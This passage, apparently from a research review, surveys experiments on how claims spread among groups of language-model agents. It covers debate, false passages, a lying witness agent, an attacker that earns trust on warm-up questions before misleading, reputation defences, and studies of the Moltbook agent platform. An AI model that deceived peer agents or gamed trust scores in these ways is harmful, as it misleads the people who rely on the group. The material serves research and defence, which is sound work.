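With the largest model, the effect of debate went from a slight loss to a gain of almost 5 points. The agents had no answer key during the debates, but their training had depended on one, so verified outcomes had already improved their judgement. The improvement was much smaller outside mathematics. On four other tasks, debate lowered scores by 1.2 points on average after ordinary training and raised them by 0.2 points after self-debate training.

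Choi and colleagues used an answer key during the debate to freeze each agent's answer for the remaining rounds once it was correct. On formal logic, accuracy after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. Part of that gain comes from repeated guessing, because an agent gets several chances to pick the right option and keeps it once it does. They also tried replacing the answer key with the group's majority answer, for example by having agents keep any answer that matched it. This recovered much of the accuracy that debate had lost on arithmetic, but average accuracy across benchmarks was only about 76%, no better than a vote without discussion.

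### Switching from right to wrong

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) put GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B into groups of three, in ten combinations, and had each group debate for two rounds. Agents switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than from wrong to right. If they had updated neutrally, the two kinds of switch would have been equally common on average.

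On CommonsenseQA, debate lowered the accuracy of the majority vote in all ten combinations, by between 0.8 and 8 points. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it lowered accuracy in seven. Debate helped more often than it hurt only on the school maths problems, where it raised accuracy in six of the ten combinations, by at most 4.4 points. This may be because a mistake in a short calculation is easier to find than a mistake in a judgement about everyday life.

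Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with them. Wynn and colleagues tried to counter this by telling agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and that their goal was to maximise the total. This didn't reduce switches from right to wrong, and in many cases they increased. That doesn't show that the agents preferred agreement to accuracy, because an agent aiming for accuracy may still change its answer if it takes two opposing answers as evidence that it has made a mistake. The ordinary instructions also asked for an "updated answer", which may have encouraged changes. All three models are old and fairly weak, and more capable ones may be better at recognising a bad argument.

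### Honest agents with a false source

Agents in a working system often read different documents, some of which contain errors. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, with no agent trying to deceive the others. (Jonas Becker, the lead author, is not the Becker of the candy-jar experiments.) They gave some members of a three-agent group a short false passage that supported a wrong answer, presented as extra information. The questions covered everyday reasoning, moral judgements and facts from the web. The agents ran Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B.

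Becker and colleagues compared each debate with a vote among three independent answers from the same model, with the same number of agents reading the false passage. This comparison separates the effect of the conversation from the effect of voting. Suppose an agent is right 85% of the time without the passage and 30% of the time with it. If one of three independent agents reads the passage, a majority vote is right 80% of the time. A debate that also scores 80% does much better than the misinformed agent alone, but the conversation has added nothing, because the two agents who didn't read the passage can outvote the third without it.

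When one of three agents was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than a vote among agents that answered separately. On moral judgements, debate was worse with all three models, by 7 to 12 points when it ended in a vote. The misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others during debate, which it can't do when they answer separately.

Discussion has more to correct when most agents have read the false passage. In the example above, a vote is right only 45% of the time with two misinformed agents and 22% with three. With two or three misinformed agents, debates among GLM and GPT-OSS agents scored up to 24 points higher than the vote. Llama's results were mixed, and on everyday reasoning its debates scored about 7 points lower than the vote. Agents that have read the same false passage may be able to help one another because each still has knowledge from training that contradicts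 it, and one agent's doubts may lead another to use that knowledge. Debate recovered only part of the lost accuracy, however, and when all three agents had read the passage, it still scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that hadn't.

When uninformed agents disagreed with another agent, they were no more likely to adopt its answer if it was misinformed than if it was uninformed. But misinformed agents disagreed with the others much more often, so they had more chances to persuade them. Other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when it spoke last (24–62% of disagreements) than when it spoke first (at most 17%).

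Becker and colleagues added a one-sentence warning to the instructions that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read a false passage, the warning recovered up to 18 points of accuracy in debates that ended in a vote. It did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true. A separate agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy, probably because the others had already stated their answers.

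### Evidence spread across five witnesses

In all these experiments, every agent saw the whole question. For *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) instead wrote 120 puzzles that no agent could solve alone. In each puzzle, five characters move an object from place to place, and the agents have to work out where it ends up. In one, a turnip starts in a green pantry and moves to a blue box, then to a green bottle, then back to the pantry. Each agent plays one character and knows only about the moves that character made or saw. At least one set of three characters together knows enough to work out the full sequence.

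The agents first answered alone, then read one another's testimony, and then discussed the puzzle for three rounds. Yan and colleagues ran every puzzle twice with each of three recent models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok 4.5), once with all agents honest and once with an agent that had seen the final move lying about it. A second agent had also seen that move and told the truth in both versions.

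Excluding the agent that lied in the second version, at least three of the other four agreed on the true location in 72.5% of the honest runs and 14.2% of the runs with a liar. Grok 4.5 did best when all the agents were honest and worst when one lied. In the failed runs with a liar, the majority backed the false location about half the time, and the group reached no conclusion in the rest.

By the last round, the three agents other than the liar and the honest witness endorsed the liar's account in about 71% of their statements and the honest witness's in about 25%. Yan and colleagues also counted how many times agents had passed each account on. Among agents whose statements drew on only one account, the false account was on average 2.7 steps from its source by the last round, and the true account 1.3 steps. Many agents eventually drew on both accounts, but fewer than 45% of those agents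 voted for the truth.

This need not mean that false statements are inherently more convincing. In a third of the puzzles, the liar invented an extra move after the real last one, and the groups did worst with this type of lie. In the turnip puzzle, the liar can say that the turnip later went back into the bottle, which doesn't contradict another agent's honest report of putting it in the pantry. An agent that believes both reports should conclude that the turnip is in the bottle. As with the fish-care agents and their handbook, the same reports would be correct if that move had really happened.

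In the study by Becker and colleagues, by contrast, the agents' own knowledge often pointed to the right answer. On everyday reasoning, giving one agent a true passage produced 48–81% of the gain from giving it to all three, but giving one agent a false passage produced only 25–28% of the corresponding loss. Agents can resist a false report better when they have an independent reason to doubt it. The models in the turnip puzzles also used little or no extended reasoning, which may have made conflicts between accounts harder to notice.

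Yan and colleagues then tested, using only GPT-5.5, whether the liar had to remain in the discussion to mislead the group. When the key witness gave no evidence and left, the other four agents still found the truth in 93 of 120 runs (77.5%). When the witness gave false testimony and left before the discussion, they found the truth in only about 31% of runs. The result was similar when the witness stayed and kept lying. The honest agents kept the false account going by repeating it to one another.

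Adding agents with no evidence of their own reduced the number of wrong conclusions but didn't help the group find the truth. Three observers that read the finished discussion reached a majority for the false location in 18 runs, while the participants did so in 51. The observers reached a majority for the truth in 32 runs and the participants in 31. When observers took part in the discussion, the whole group's majorities for the false location fell by 90%, but its majorities for the truth also became less common. The observers made the group more cautious, which is useful if acting on a false belief would do more harm than leaving the question open.

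### False claims that outlast their source

A false claim may last even longer when agents can write it down where others will find it. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare this with the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory. They invented 540 claims, such as that a new member had joined a real pop group. In each trial, one agent promoted a claim to five honest agents for ten rounds. Each round, the agents searched a small simulated web, read messages from their neighbours and updated their private memories. The promoter also published articles supporting the claim, as did honest agents once they accepted it.

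When the researchers asked ten models about the claims directly, the models accepted 0–9% of them. By the end of the trials, the share of honest agents that accepted a claim ranged from 34% to 96%, depending on the model and the network. The average over three network shapes was 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, 50% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for Qwen3-32B. For most models, network shape made little difference to the final share.

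Four Qwen models accepted impossible claims, such as the existence of a largest prime number, at an average rate of 82%. Accepting a report of a new band member is reasonable if several articles support it and none contradicts it, but the same support doesn't justify accepting an impossible claim.

Yu and colleagues withdrew the promoter at round 5 in some trials with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by less than 1 point at every level of plausibility. But the promoter's articles were still on the simulated web, so its departure removed very little of the evidence for the claim. In a separate test where agents didn't interact, Qwen3-8B accepted claims 88% of the time when one of ten search results was a false article. Republishing can add to the false evidence, but acceptance also stayed high in trials where honest agents never published anything.

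The researchers tried several defences with Qwen3-8B. They applied the reminder and the labels from the start, and the corrections only after the promoter had left.

| Defence | Honest agents accepting the false claim at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Labelling the original web pages as official | 83.4% |
| Reminding agents to think independently and judge the evidence | 79.7% |
| Publishing articles that refute the claim | 57.1% |
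| Sending every honest agent a correction | 27.8% |

The general reminder was much less effective here than the warning in the study by Becker and colleagues. Agents in that study could often use their own knowledge, whereas agents reading about an invented product or person have only the articles. The corrections worked better because they addressed the specific claim, but they require an already verified outcome for that claim. More than a quarter of the agents still accepted the claim after a direct correction.

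### New evidence and new opinions

Conversation can add evidence only if agents start with different evidence. Before the agents in the turnip puzzles read one another's testimony, no group had a majority for the truth, and more than 75% of the votes were "unknown". Reading the testimony raised the share of honest groups with a majority for the truth to about 62%, and three rounds of discussion added only another 11 percentage points. The finding that voting does as well as debate therefore doesn't apply to agents that divide up the work and see different files or use different tools.

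In the benchmark debates, agents running the same model on the same question had no such evidence to share. They could still offer better arguments, but these help only if other agents can judge them. Self-debate training improved that ability, at least in mathematics. Without it, agents mostly learned how many others agreed with them, which a vote already counts. Becker and colleagues' debates used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for three independent answers. With the same number of tokens, an agent might do better to look up a source that none of the others has read.

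False evidence spreads through the same channels as true evidence, and just as quickly. When a witness lied in the turnip puzzles, about 85% of the final gap between honest and dishonest runs had appeared once the agents had read the testimony. The discussion that followed raised the share of groups whose majority favored the false location by 16 percentage points. Yu and colleagues tested each channel separately with Qwen3-8B. Acceptance of the invented claims was 85% with web search alone, 27.5% with conversation alone, and 84% with search, conversation and memory together. In both experiments, the best time to check a report would have been before the agents read it.

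## Experiments with trust weights among language-model agents

Agents that cannot check every report can still give more weight to sources that have been reliable. Researchers have tried several ways of setting these trust weights in groups of language models. Some score the agents against known answers while the group is working. Others use known answers only to train a model that later judges the agents, or do not use them at all.

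### Scoring agents on known answers

Abedini and colleagues used known answers to protect their groups against the attacker that keeps defending a wrong answer. The owner of the system keeps the trust matrix and labels every message with its sender's trust weight, but agents never see their own weights. The instructions tell listeners to add up the weights behind each option and follow the most trusted agents, even when a majority disagrees.

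In the warm-up version, the agents first answer ten questions whose answers the owner knows. Every listener i then gives agent j the weight

T_ij = (share of the ten questions that agent j got right)²

and the weight stays the same for the rest of the run. (These weights don't add up to 1, but only their relative sizes matter.) An agent with eight right answers gets 0.64 and one with five gets 0.25, so squaring widens the gap between good and bad agents. It also magnifies luck. An agent that is right 80% of the time has about a 1 in 8 chance of scoring six or lower, which would give it a weight of 0.36 at most.

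In the random-check version, every weight starts at 0.5, and the owner checks a random 20% of the questions the group discusses. After each check, the weight on agent j moves, with some smoothing, towards 1 if the agent's first answer was right and towards 0 if it was wrong. The weights do not change on the other questions. A third version starts with the warm-up and continues with random checks.

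All three versions score the answer an agent gives before it hears the others, which avoids the problem Eger found with scoring final beliefs. However, an attacker could open with the right answer, keep its good score, and argue for a wrong answer later.

The table shows how often an honest agent started with the right answer and finished with a wrong one, averaged over three attacker positions and two question sets. In the last two columns, the attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly and misleads only afterwards.

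| Model | No trust weights | Random checks | Warm-up | Warm-up, attacker earns trust first | Warm-up and random checks, attacker earns trust first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

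Against an ordinary attacker, the warm-up cut the loss of right answers by half or more in all five models, and random checks helped in four. But an attacker that earned trust first did far more damage than it could have without trust weights. On average, the rate of lost right answers rose from 0.22 to 0.73.

The weights alone hardly explain such a large rise. An attacker with a perfect warm-up score has a weight of 1. In a complete network of six agents where each honest agent has a weight of 0.64, the attacker receives 28% of the total weight an honest agent gives its neighbours, compared with 20% under equal weights. The instruction to treat trust weights as the main reason for choosing an answer probably matters more.

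Adding random checks after the warm-up brought the average rate back to 0.22, the same as with no defence. Random checks alone had a lower rate than this combination in every model, though only slightly in some, and they leave the attacker no warm-up to exploit. An owner who expects patient attackers therefore has good reason to skip the warm-up. Abedini and colleagues point out that random checks can still miss an attacker who wants to influence only a few particular decisions, of a kind that the checked questions don't cover.

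### Judging peers by their past answers

When no owner scores the agents, an agent can try to work out whom to trust. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, gave an agent five earlier questions and its four peers' answers to each. The history doesn't mark which answers were right, so at this stage the agent has to judge them from its own knowledge.

In the method's first step, the agent reads only the history and names the most reliable peer. In the second, it receives that judgement, a new question and the peers' new answers, but not the history. The researchers separated the steps because small models that received everything at once made little use of the history. Those models' accuracy usually changed little when a reliable and an unreliable peer swapped roles on the new question.

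In the harder version of the test, one peer was always right and the other three were always wrong. The table shows how often the agent named the right peer when the peers gave only their final answers. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

| Model | MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning in many subjects) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96.7% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.7% | 40.0% |
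| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.3% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 98.9% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.8% | 92.5% |

The two small Qwen models had also been trained with rewards for naming the peer that the researchers knew to be reliable, so verified outcomes had already shaped their judgement. The larger models did well without this training.

An agent can judge its peers simply by answering the old questions itself and seeing who agrees. If it gets half of them right, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the three bad peers' answers, it would pick the reliable peer about two times in three. Qwen3-8B answers about half of the GPQA questions correctly on its own, but it named the reliable peer only 40% of the time. This kind of trust resembles bounded confidence, in which agents listen to those who already agree with them. An agent that shares a peer's misconception will count the peer's resulting mistakes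 as correct answers.

Real peers are also harder to tell apart than one peer that is always right and three that are always wrong. Suppose one peer is right 80% of the time and another 60%. Over five questions, the better peer gets more right answers only 64% of the time, so even knowing the correct answers would not always reveal which peer is better.

Knowing the peers' track records raised the accuracy of the three larger models on MMLU-Pro by 3 to 13 percentage points, compared with seeing only the peers' new answers. But it hurt accuracy when the trusted peer was wrong on the new question and a peer with a bad record was right. Gemini 3 Flash answered 90% of the GPQA questions correctly alone and 97.5% with a reliable peer, but only 35% when that peer became wrong. GPT-5 mini fell only from 85% to 75%, perhaps because it relied more on its own reasoning.

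Zhou and colleagues also tested what happens when all four peers are wrong. Gemini 3 Flash again got 35% of the GPQA questions right. Giving it an answer it had worked out separately raised this to 55%, still far below its score with no peers.

### Agreement, a verifier and a limit on copies

MiniRep, the reputation system of Zhang and colleagues, judges each new answer before counting it, so an agent's good record does not protect a bad answer. Apart from a small adjustment for formatting, an answer's quality score is usually

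0.25 × (agreement with other answers) + 0.75 × (verifier's estimate that the answer is right)

The verifier is a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers trained it to recognise right and wrong answers. MiniRep therefore relies on verified outcomes through the verifier's training, but it uses no known answers while it runs.

A second small model checks for suspicious behaviour, such as attempts to override other agents' instructions or false claims that everybody agrees. If MiniRep flags an answer of average quality, the agent that wrote it keeps less than a hundred-thousandth of its usual weight on that question, and its weight stays low for at least the next three questions.

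MiniRep also limits the influence of agents that run the same model. Together, m copies can have at most

1 + 0.15 (√m − 1)

times the weight of the most heavily weighted copy. The shared-error formula shows why such a limit makes sense. It gives the number of independent agents that the copies are worth, and that is the weight a statistician would give them as a group. With the error correlation of 0.906 in Fortuna and Bertalanič's median model, the numbers are:

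| Copies of one model | Total weight if each copy counts fully | MiniRep's limit | Equivalent number of independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.32 | 1.09 |
| 30 | 30 | 1.67 | 1.10 |

Suppose six copies of one model give the same wrong answer and four agents running four other models give the right one. With equal votes, the wrong answer wins six to four. Under the limit, the six copies have a combined weight of 1.22 against 4 for the other agents, so the right answer wins. If the six copies were right and the other four agents shared a mistake, the limit would make the wrong answer win.

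The limit does not address errors that different models share, and it requires a reliable record of which model each agent runs. It can also shift weight toward weak models. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test groups, seven agents ran the three best models and three agents ran three weak ones. Before any adjustment for quality, the limit raises the weak models' share of the weight from 30% to 48%.

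The researchers tested MiniRep on 100 hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. Each group had ten agents, including up to three attackers. The agents did not discuss the problems, and every method combined the same set of answers. Without attacks, MiniRep got 66.75% right, while the best of seven alternatives, a plain majority vote, got 59.25%. Averaged over 112 combinations of group, attackers and type of attack, MiniRep scored 61.95% and the best alternative, Beta reputation, scored 54.37%.

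Beta reputation weights an agent by its average past quality, starting from a neutral guess:

(1 + sum of its quality scores) / (2 + number of tasks)

EigenTrust, which weights ratings by the raters' own scores, did no better than Beta reputation under attack. Neither method beat a plain vote when there were no attackers. But this was hardly a test of EigenTrust as Kamvar and colleagues designed it. The agents did not rate one another, so the researchers gave every agent the same ratings, which came from the verifier. With identical ratings, the formula reduces to

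0.85 × (agent's share of the positive ratings) + 0.15/n

and no trust passes from one agent to another.

The comparison also doesn't show how much reputation contributed to MiniRep's lead. The other reputation methods received the verifier's scores only after each question, while MiniRep also used them beforehand. A verifier with no memory of past performance might have produced much of the gain. On the other tasks, MiniRep's advantage was smaller or absent. On Python programming, for instance, it scored 78.15% under attack, compared with 77.92% for the best alternative. Without attacks, it did slightly worse than a plain vote.

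Some of the attackers behaved well for 30 tasks before they began to mislead. A reputation based only on past behavior reacts slowly to this change. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 for quality on each of 30 tasks and 0.1 on each of the next ten. Its Beta reputation falls from 0.88 to 0.69, which is still above the 0.64 of an honest agent that scored 0.65 on all 40 tasks. Zhang and colleagues reported results for such attacks on the Python tasks in eight settings. MiniRep beat the best alternative in five, tied in two and lost in one. The differences were 1 to 3 tasks out of 100, so they may be due to chance.

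### Reputations that each agent keeps for itself

MiniRep and the defence tested by Abedini and colleagues both keep all the scores in one place. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which agents may join or leave at any time and nobody is in charge. Each agent declares what kind of message it can handle, and the network routes messages accordingly. Each agent also has a "watchdog" that makes Bayesian estimates of the reliability of the agent's peers and isolates those that seem malicious. The complete system outperformed existing methods on five benchmarks.

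Verified outcomes enter such a network only if its watchdogs test the contents of messages instead of just prompting another language model to evaluate them.

Agents that merge their reputation records can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose agent 1 has received eight good messages and two bad ones from a peer. Starting from a neutral guess, it estimates the peer's reliability at 9/12, or 0.75. Agent 2 has no experience of the peer, so it copies agent 1's counts and later sends them back. If agent 1 adds these to its own, it now records 16 good messages and 4 bad ones. Its estimate rises only to 0.77, but seems to rest on twice as much evidence. This is the same persuasion bias that affects beliefs under repeated averaging. Agents can avoid it by recording who observed what and merging only first-hand observations.

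### Confidence as a weight

Agents can also weight each answer by the confidence of the agent that gave it. In the neutral debate that Choi and colleagues analysed, every answer counts equally, and the expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents report their confidence from 0 to 10 with each answer. They argue that weighting answers by confidence lets beliefs move towards the right answer, provided that confidence is correlated with correctness.

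A case with one speaker and one listener shows why. Suppose the listener's counts for all the answers add up to S, and both agents believe in the right answer with probability p. The speaker gives the right answer with probability p. The listener adds c₁ to the right answer's count if it hears that answer, and c₀ to a wrong answer's count if it hears a wrong one. In the neutral debate, both numbers are 1. The expected change in the listener's belief is

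p(1 − p) × [c₁/(S + c₁) − c₀/(S + c₀)]

The bracket is positive if c₁ is larger than c₀, meaning the speaker is more confident when it is right. With S = 5, p = 0.6 and confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the expected belief rises from 0.6 to about 0.615 if the speaker's confidence is 0.8 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. It stays at 0.6 if confidence is the same either way. If the two confidence values are swapped, so that the speaker is more confident when it is wrong, the expected belief falls to about 0.585. In that case, confidence weighting makes the group worse on average, and more rounds increase the damage.

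Weighting by confidence helps only if confidence correlates with accuracy among answers to the same question. A model's confidence may predict its accuracy well overall because it is confident on easy questions and unsure on hard ones. But if all its copies report 0.55 on a particular hard question, whichever answer they give, confidence cannot help them choose. On the goldfish myth, copies that repeat the familiar claim may well sound more certain than those that doubt it, and weighting by confidence would then spread the myth.

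Zhu and colleagues recognise that language models are often overconfident, so they trained agents to report their confidence more accurately. After each training question, an agent received a reward based on

log(w) if its answer was right, and log(1 − w) if it was wrong

where w is its stated confidence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that is right 70% of the time earns the most, on average, by reporting 0.7. A further reward for right answers taught agents to make use of one another's confidence. As with MiniRep's verifier, known answers enter during training and not during the debate.

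The researchers also changed how a debate's starting answers are chosen. The model produces more answers than the debate needs, and a program keeps the set with the most distinct ones. This makes it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right answer, but it discards information about how common each answer was. Suppose seven out of ten answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways. The most varied set of five contains two right answers, so the right answer's share falls from 70% to 40%. A simple vote among the original ten would have found the right answer, but the agents now have to reach it through debate. The researchers' methods still did consistently better than both ordinary debate and a majority vote on six question-answering benchmarks.

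### Agents that choose their own links

*Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes experiments with 100 agents of two types, which differed in their model, its size or their assigned role. A network starts with four agents and no links. As it grows, one agent writes a message to persuade another to connect, and the recipient decides how strong the link should be. The agents never learn who was right, so no verified outcome affects these decisions.

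Agent types that were already prominent tended to attract more links, partly because the program that arranged the meetings selected agents from those types more often. The recipients' decisions could strengthen or weaken that advantage.

Attention centred on the stronger models when the agent types differed in model size within one family, but on weaker models under some assigned roles. True evidence spread through networks centred on strong models, while networks centred on weak models amplified false claims.

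Golub and Jackson call a network wise if every agent's influence shrinks to zero as the network grows. An experiment with 100 agents cannot show whether its network would be wise. Bullo and colleagues' result implies that this depends on whether the preference for well-linked agents is stronger than proportional.

Even if every agent's influence shrinks to zero, a whole type can keep most of the influence, and agents of one type may run the same model. Suppose half the agents run model A and half run model B, and A's agents have 80% of the influence, spread equally among them. In a network of 100, each of them has only 1.6%, and this share goes to zero as the network grows. The network therefore passes Golub and Jackson's test. But if errors have a correlation of 0.906 among copies of one model and none between the two models, the variance of the consensus never falls below

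0.906 × (0.8² + 0.2²) σ² ≈ 0.62σ²

The network is then equivalent to about 1.6 independent agents, however large it grows. If influence were divided equally between the models, it would be equivalent to 2.2. For language models, therefore, no single model should keep lasting influence, just as no single agent should, unless the model is accurate enough to justify it.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy also varied how strongly the network favoured prominent agents. A stronger preference improved the group's answers when the central agents were capable, and a weaker one helped when they were less capable. Anyone adjusting this setting therefore needs to know how capable the central agents are, which they can assess by, for example, scoring the agents on questions with known answers.

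## Observation of deployed agent networks

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers decided which agents heard from which others and knew the right answers. Agents also exchange claims outside the laboratory, where perhaps nobody has checked the answers. Most research on these live networks concerns Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. By February, according to *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (2026), one directory listed more than 50 sites and services for agents, including forums, games and a professional network.

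### What decides whom an agent hears

Moltbook works much like the discussion site Reddit. Agents post in topic communities, comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down, and each agent has a public reputation score called karma. Most agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that such an agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

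According to a copy of Moltbook's instructions on skills.sh, an agent's personal feed contains posts from the agents it follows and the communities it subscribes to, and the agent can sort them by popularity or date. Another copy, from LM Studio, adds that an agent may have to solve a maths puzzle before its post appears. The puzzle tests the agent and does not check whether the post is true.

Zhang and colleagues mention three other systems in their paper on MiniRep. The Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different providers find and communicate with one another. The ERC-8004 standard includes a reputation registry, where people and programs can post and look up feedback about agents. Amazon's AWS Marketplace lets customers rate the agents they buy.

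| System | What decides whom an agent hears or trusts | Does a verified outcome change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | Follows, subscriptions, and ranking by popularity or date | Only if agents check posts before voting or following |
| Agent2Agent | Whoever builds or runs the listening agent | Only if that person adds a check |
| ERC-8004 reputation registry | Feedback from others | Only if the feedback is based on one |
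| AWS Marketplace | Customer ratings | Only if customers check the agent's work before rating it |

Ratings can contain real evidence. A customer who runs an agent's program and sees it crash can report a verified outcome. But a rating covers the whole product, so a cheap, fast agent that is sometimes wrong may score as well as a slower one that is nearly always right.

### Votes and attention on Moltbook

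Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March 2026. The top 1% of agents received 43.5% of upvotes on posts, while more than half of posts received none. Upvotes barely correlated with a post's length (0.06) or with whether it contained a link (0.02). They correlated more with the number of comments (0.32), probably because early votes make a post more visible. These figures don't show whether votes favour accurate posts, since neither length nor links measure accuracy.

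Posts received only 0.6% as many downvotes as upvotes, whereas on Reddit downvotes typically make up 10–20% of votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that the agents' checklist included commenting but, for most of the period, not voting.

Researchers disagree about what karma indicates. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no correlation between karma and follower count (0.001). They also found that the five agents with the most karma had written only about ten posts each, and concluded that these agents had not earned it by participating. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 and treats karma as a sign of trust among agents. A few accounts with very high karma and few followers could explain the difference. Neither study compares karma with accuracy.

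Activity is concentrated too. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) finds that the top 1% of agents wrote 31.7% of posts. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.84 for Moltbook and 0.47 for Reddit, where 0 means everybody contributes equally and a value close to 1 means one member contributes nearly everything. Still, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments, finds that activity and popularity are unevenly spread in much the same way as in human communities.

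Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, came closest to measuring influence as the theory defines it. They used 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the site's launch to 8 February. For each day, they built a network in which agents give weight to those whose posts and comments they reply to, then calculated PageRank, which is nearly the same as influence in the DeGroot model. The top ten agents' share of PageRank fell sharply after the first few days and stayed low, and different agents led on different days.

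That looks encouraging, because a network is wise only if every agent's influence shrinks towards zero. But this method counts anyone who comments as a listener. Two accounts wrote about 18% of the comments in the data. Other agents may have read those comments constantly, but writing them did not raise the two accounts' PageRank.

### Do agents change their views?

Li, Li and Zhou also tested whether agents influence one another. Each time an agent commented on a post, they compared that post with the agent's own posts from before and after the comment. On average, the agent's later posts were no closer in meaning to that post than its earlier ones, and the results looked much the same for randomly chosen posts from the same day. Agents also did not shift towards the kinds of posts that had won them the most votes.

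By contrast, *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a month of activity by 148,000 agents and reports that they respond strongly to social rewards and converge on the norms of their communities. Both papers' findings could hold if agents pick up a community's style but keep writing about the same subjects, or if adaptation takes longer than the 12 days that Li, Li and Zhou observed.

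Neither result shows what the agents believed. Similarity of meaning is a poor measure of belief, because an agent that switches from defending a claim to attacking it still writes about the same subject. Commenting on a post is also weak evidence that an agent considered it. Using a text classifier, Zerhoudi and colleagues found no argumentative connection between 64.6% of comments and what they replied to, and found disagreement in only 0.01%. A lack of objections to a claim is no evidence that it is true when agents almost never object.

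Even if agents clearly agreed in their replies, the cause would be uncertain. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) cautions that reply links show an association in conversation, not that one agent caused another's reaction. Two agents running the same model may write alike without influencing each other.

### How false claims fare

Nobody appears to have sampled claims from Moltbook, checked which were true, and tracked how they spread. The closest studies cover harmful posts and posts containing requests for agents to spread them.

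The security company 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from 28 January to 13 February. The model labelled 18.3% as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Most of these were labelled manipulative, a category 10a Labs warns may be too broad, and 1.5% of all posts were openly malicious, such as attempts to steal passwords. These labels measure harm rather than accuracy, so an insult could be labelled toxic without containing a false claim, while a friendly post about pets that repeats the goldfish myth could be labelled harmless.

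*Mind Viruses* (2026) looks for ideas that spread through instructions to pass them on. The researchers started with about 700,000 posts dated up to 18 March, excluding one large spam campaign. They searched these for phrases such as "repost this" and had a language model judge the matches, which left about 2,000 posts by 400 authors. In each group of similar posts, one or a few agents had written most or all of the posts, and other agents had reposted very little.

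In experiments by Yu and colleagues, by contrast, many honest agents came to accept invented claims. The two results are compatible, because an agent can believe a post without reposting it. The search would also have missed any false claim that didn't ask readers to spread it.

Agents on Moltbook seldom point one another to outside evidence. Of the 971,325 links that Zerhoudi and colleagues extracted, only 0.18% led to Wikipedia or a large archive of research papers.

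### How much of it is human?

People can post through an agent's account, and some evidently do. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to estimate how many agents this affects, using 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments over 14 days. An agent that follows its checklist on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person who prompts it at odd moments makes the intervals irregular. Ning Li therefore divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals by their mean. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% had a ratio below 0.5, which Ning Li classed as autonomous, and 54.8% had a ratio above 1, classed as human-influenced. The rest were unclear.

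When Moltbook came back after a 44-hour shutdown, every agent needed its owner to log it in again. Agents that posted irregularly made up 87.7% of the agents active in the first six hours after the site came back, compared with 36.9% overall. This shows that these agents tended to have attentive owners, but the owners could have been running automated scripts instead of prompting each post.

Zerhoudi and colleagues treat irregular timing as a sign of automation. Of the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of their study, 99 were irregular, and about a quarter of the gaps between their actions lasted less than a second, which is too short for a person to be typing. These gaps include comments, which Ning Li left out. The 54.8% figure is therefore better read as the share of agents with irregular timing than as the share under human direction.

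Owners can also direct agents before they post. 10a Labs describes the files in which owners set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules. If an agent rereads such a file every session, the file acts like the pull towards a starting belief in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, even if the owner never prompts a post.

### Does Moltbook meet the theory's conditions?

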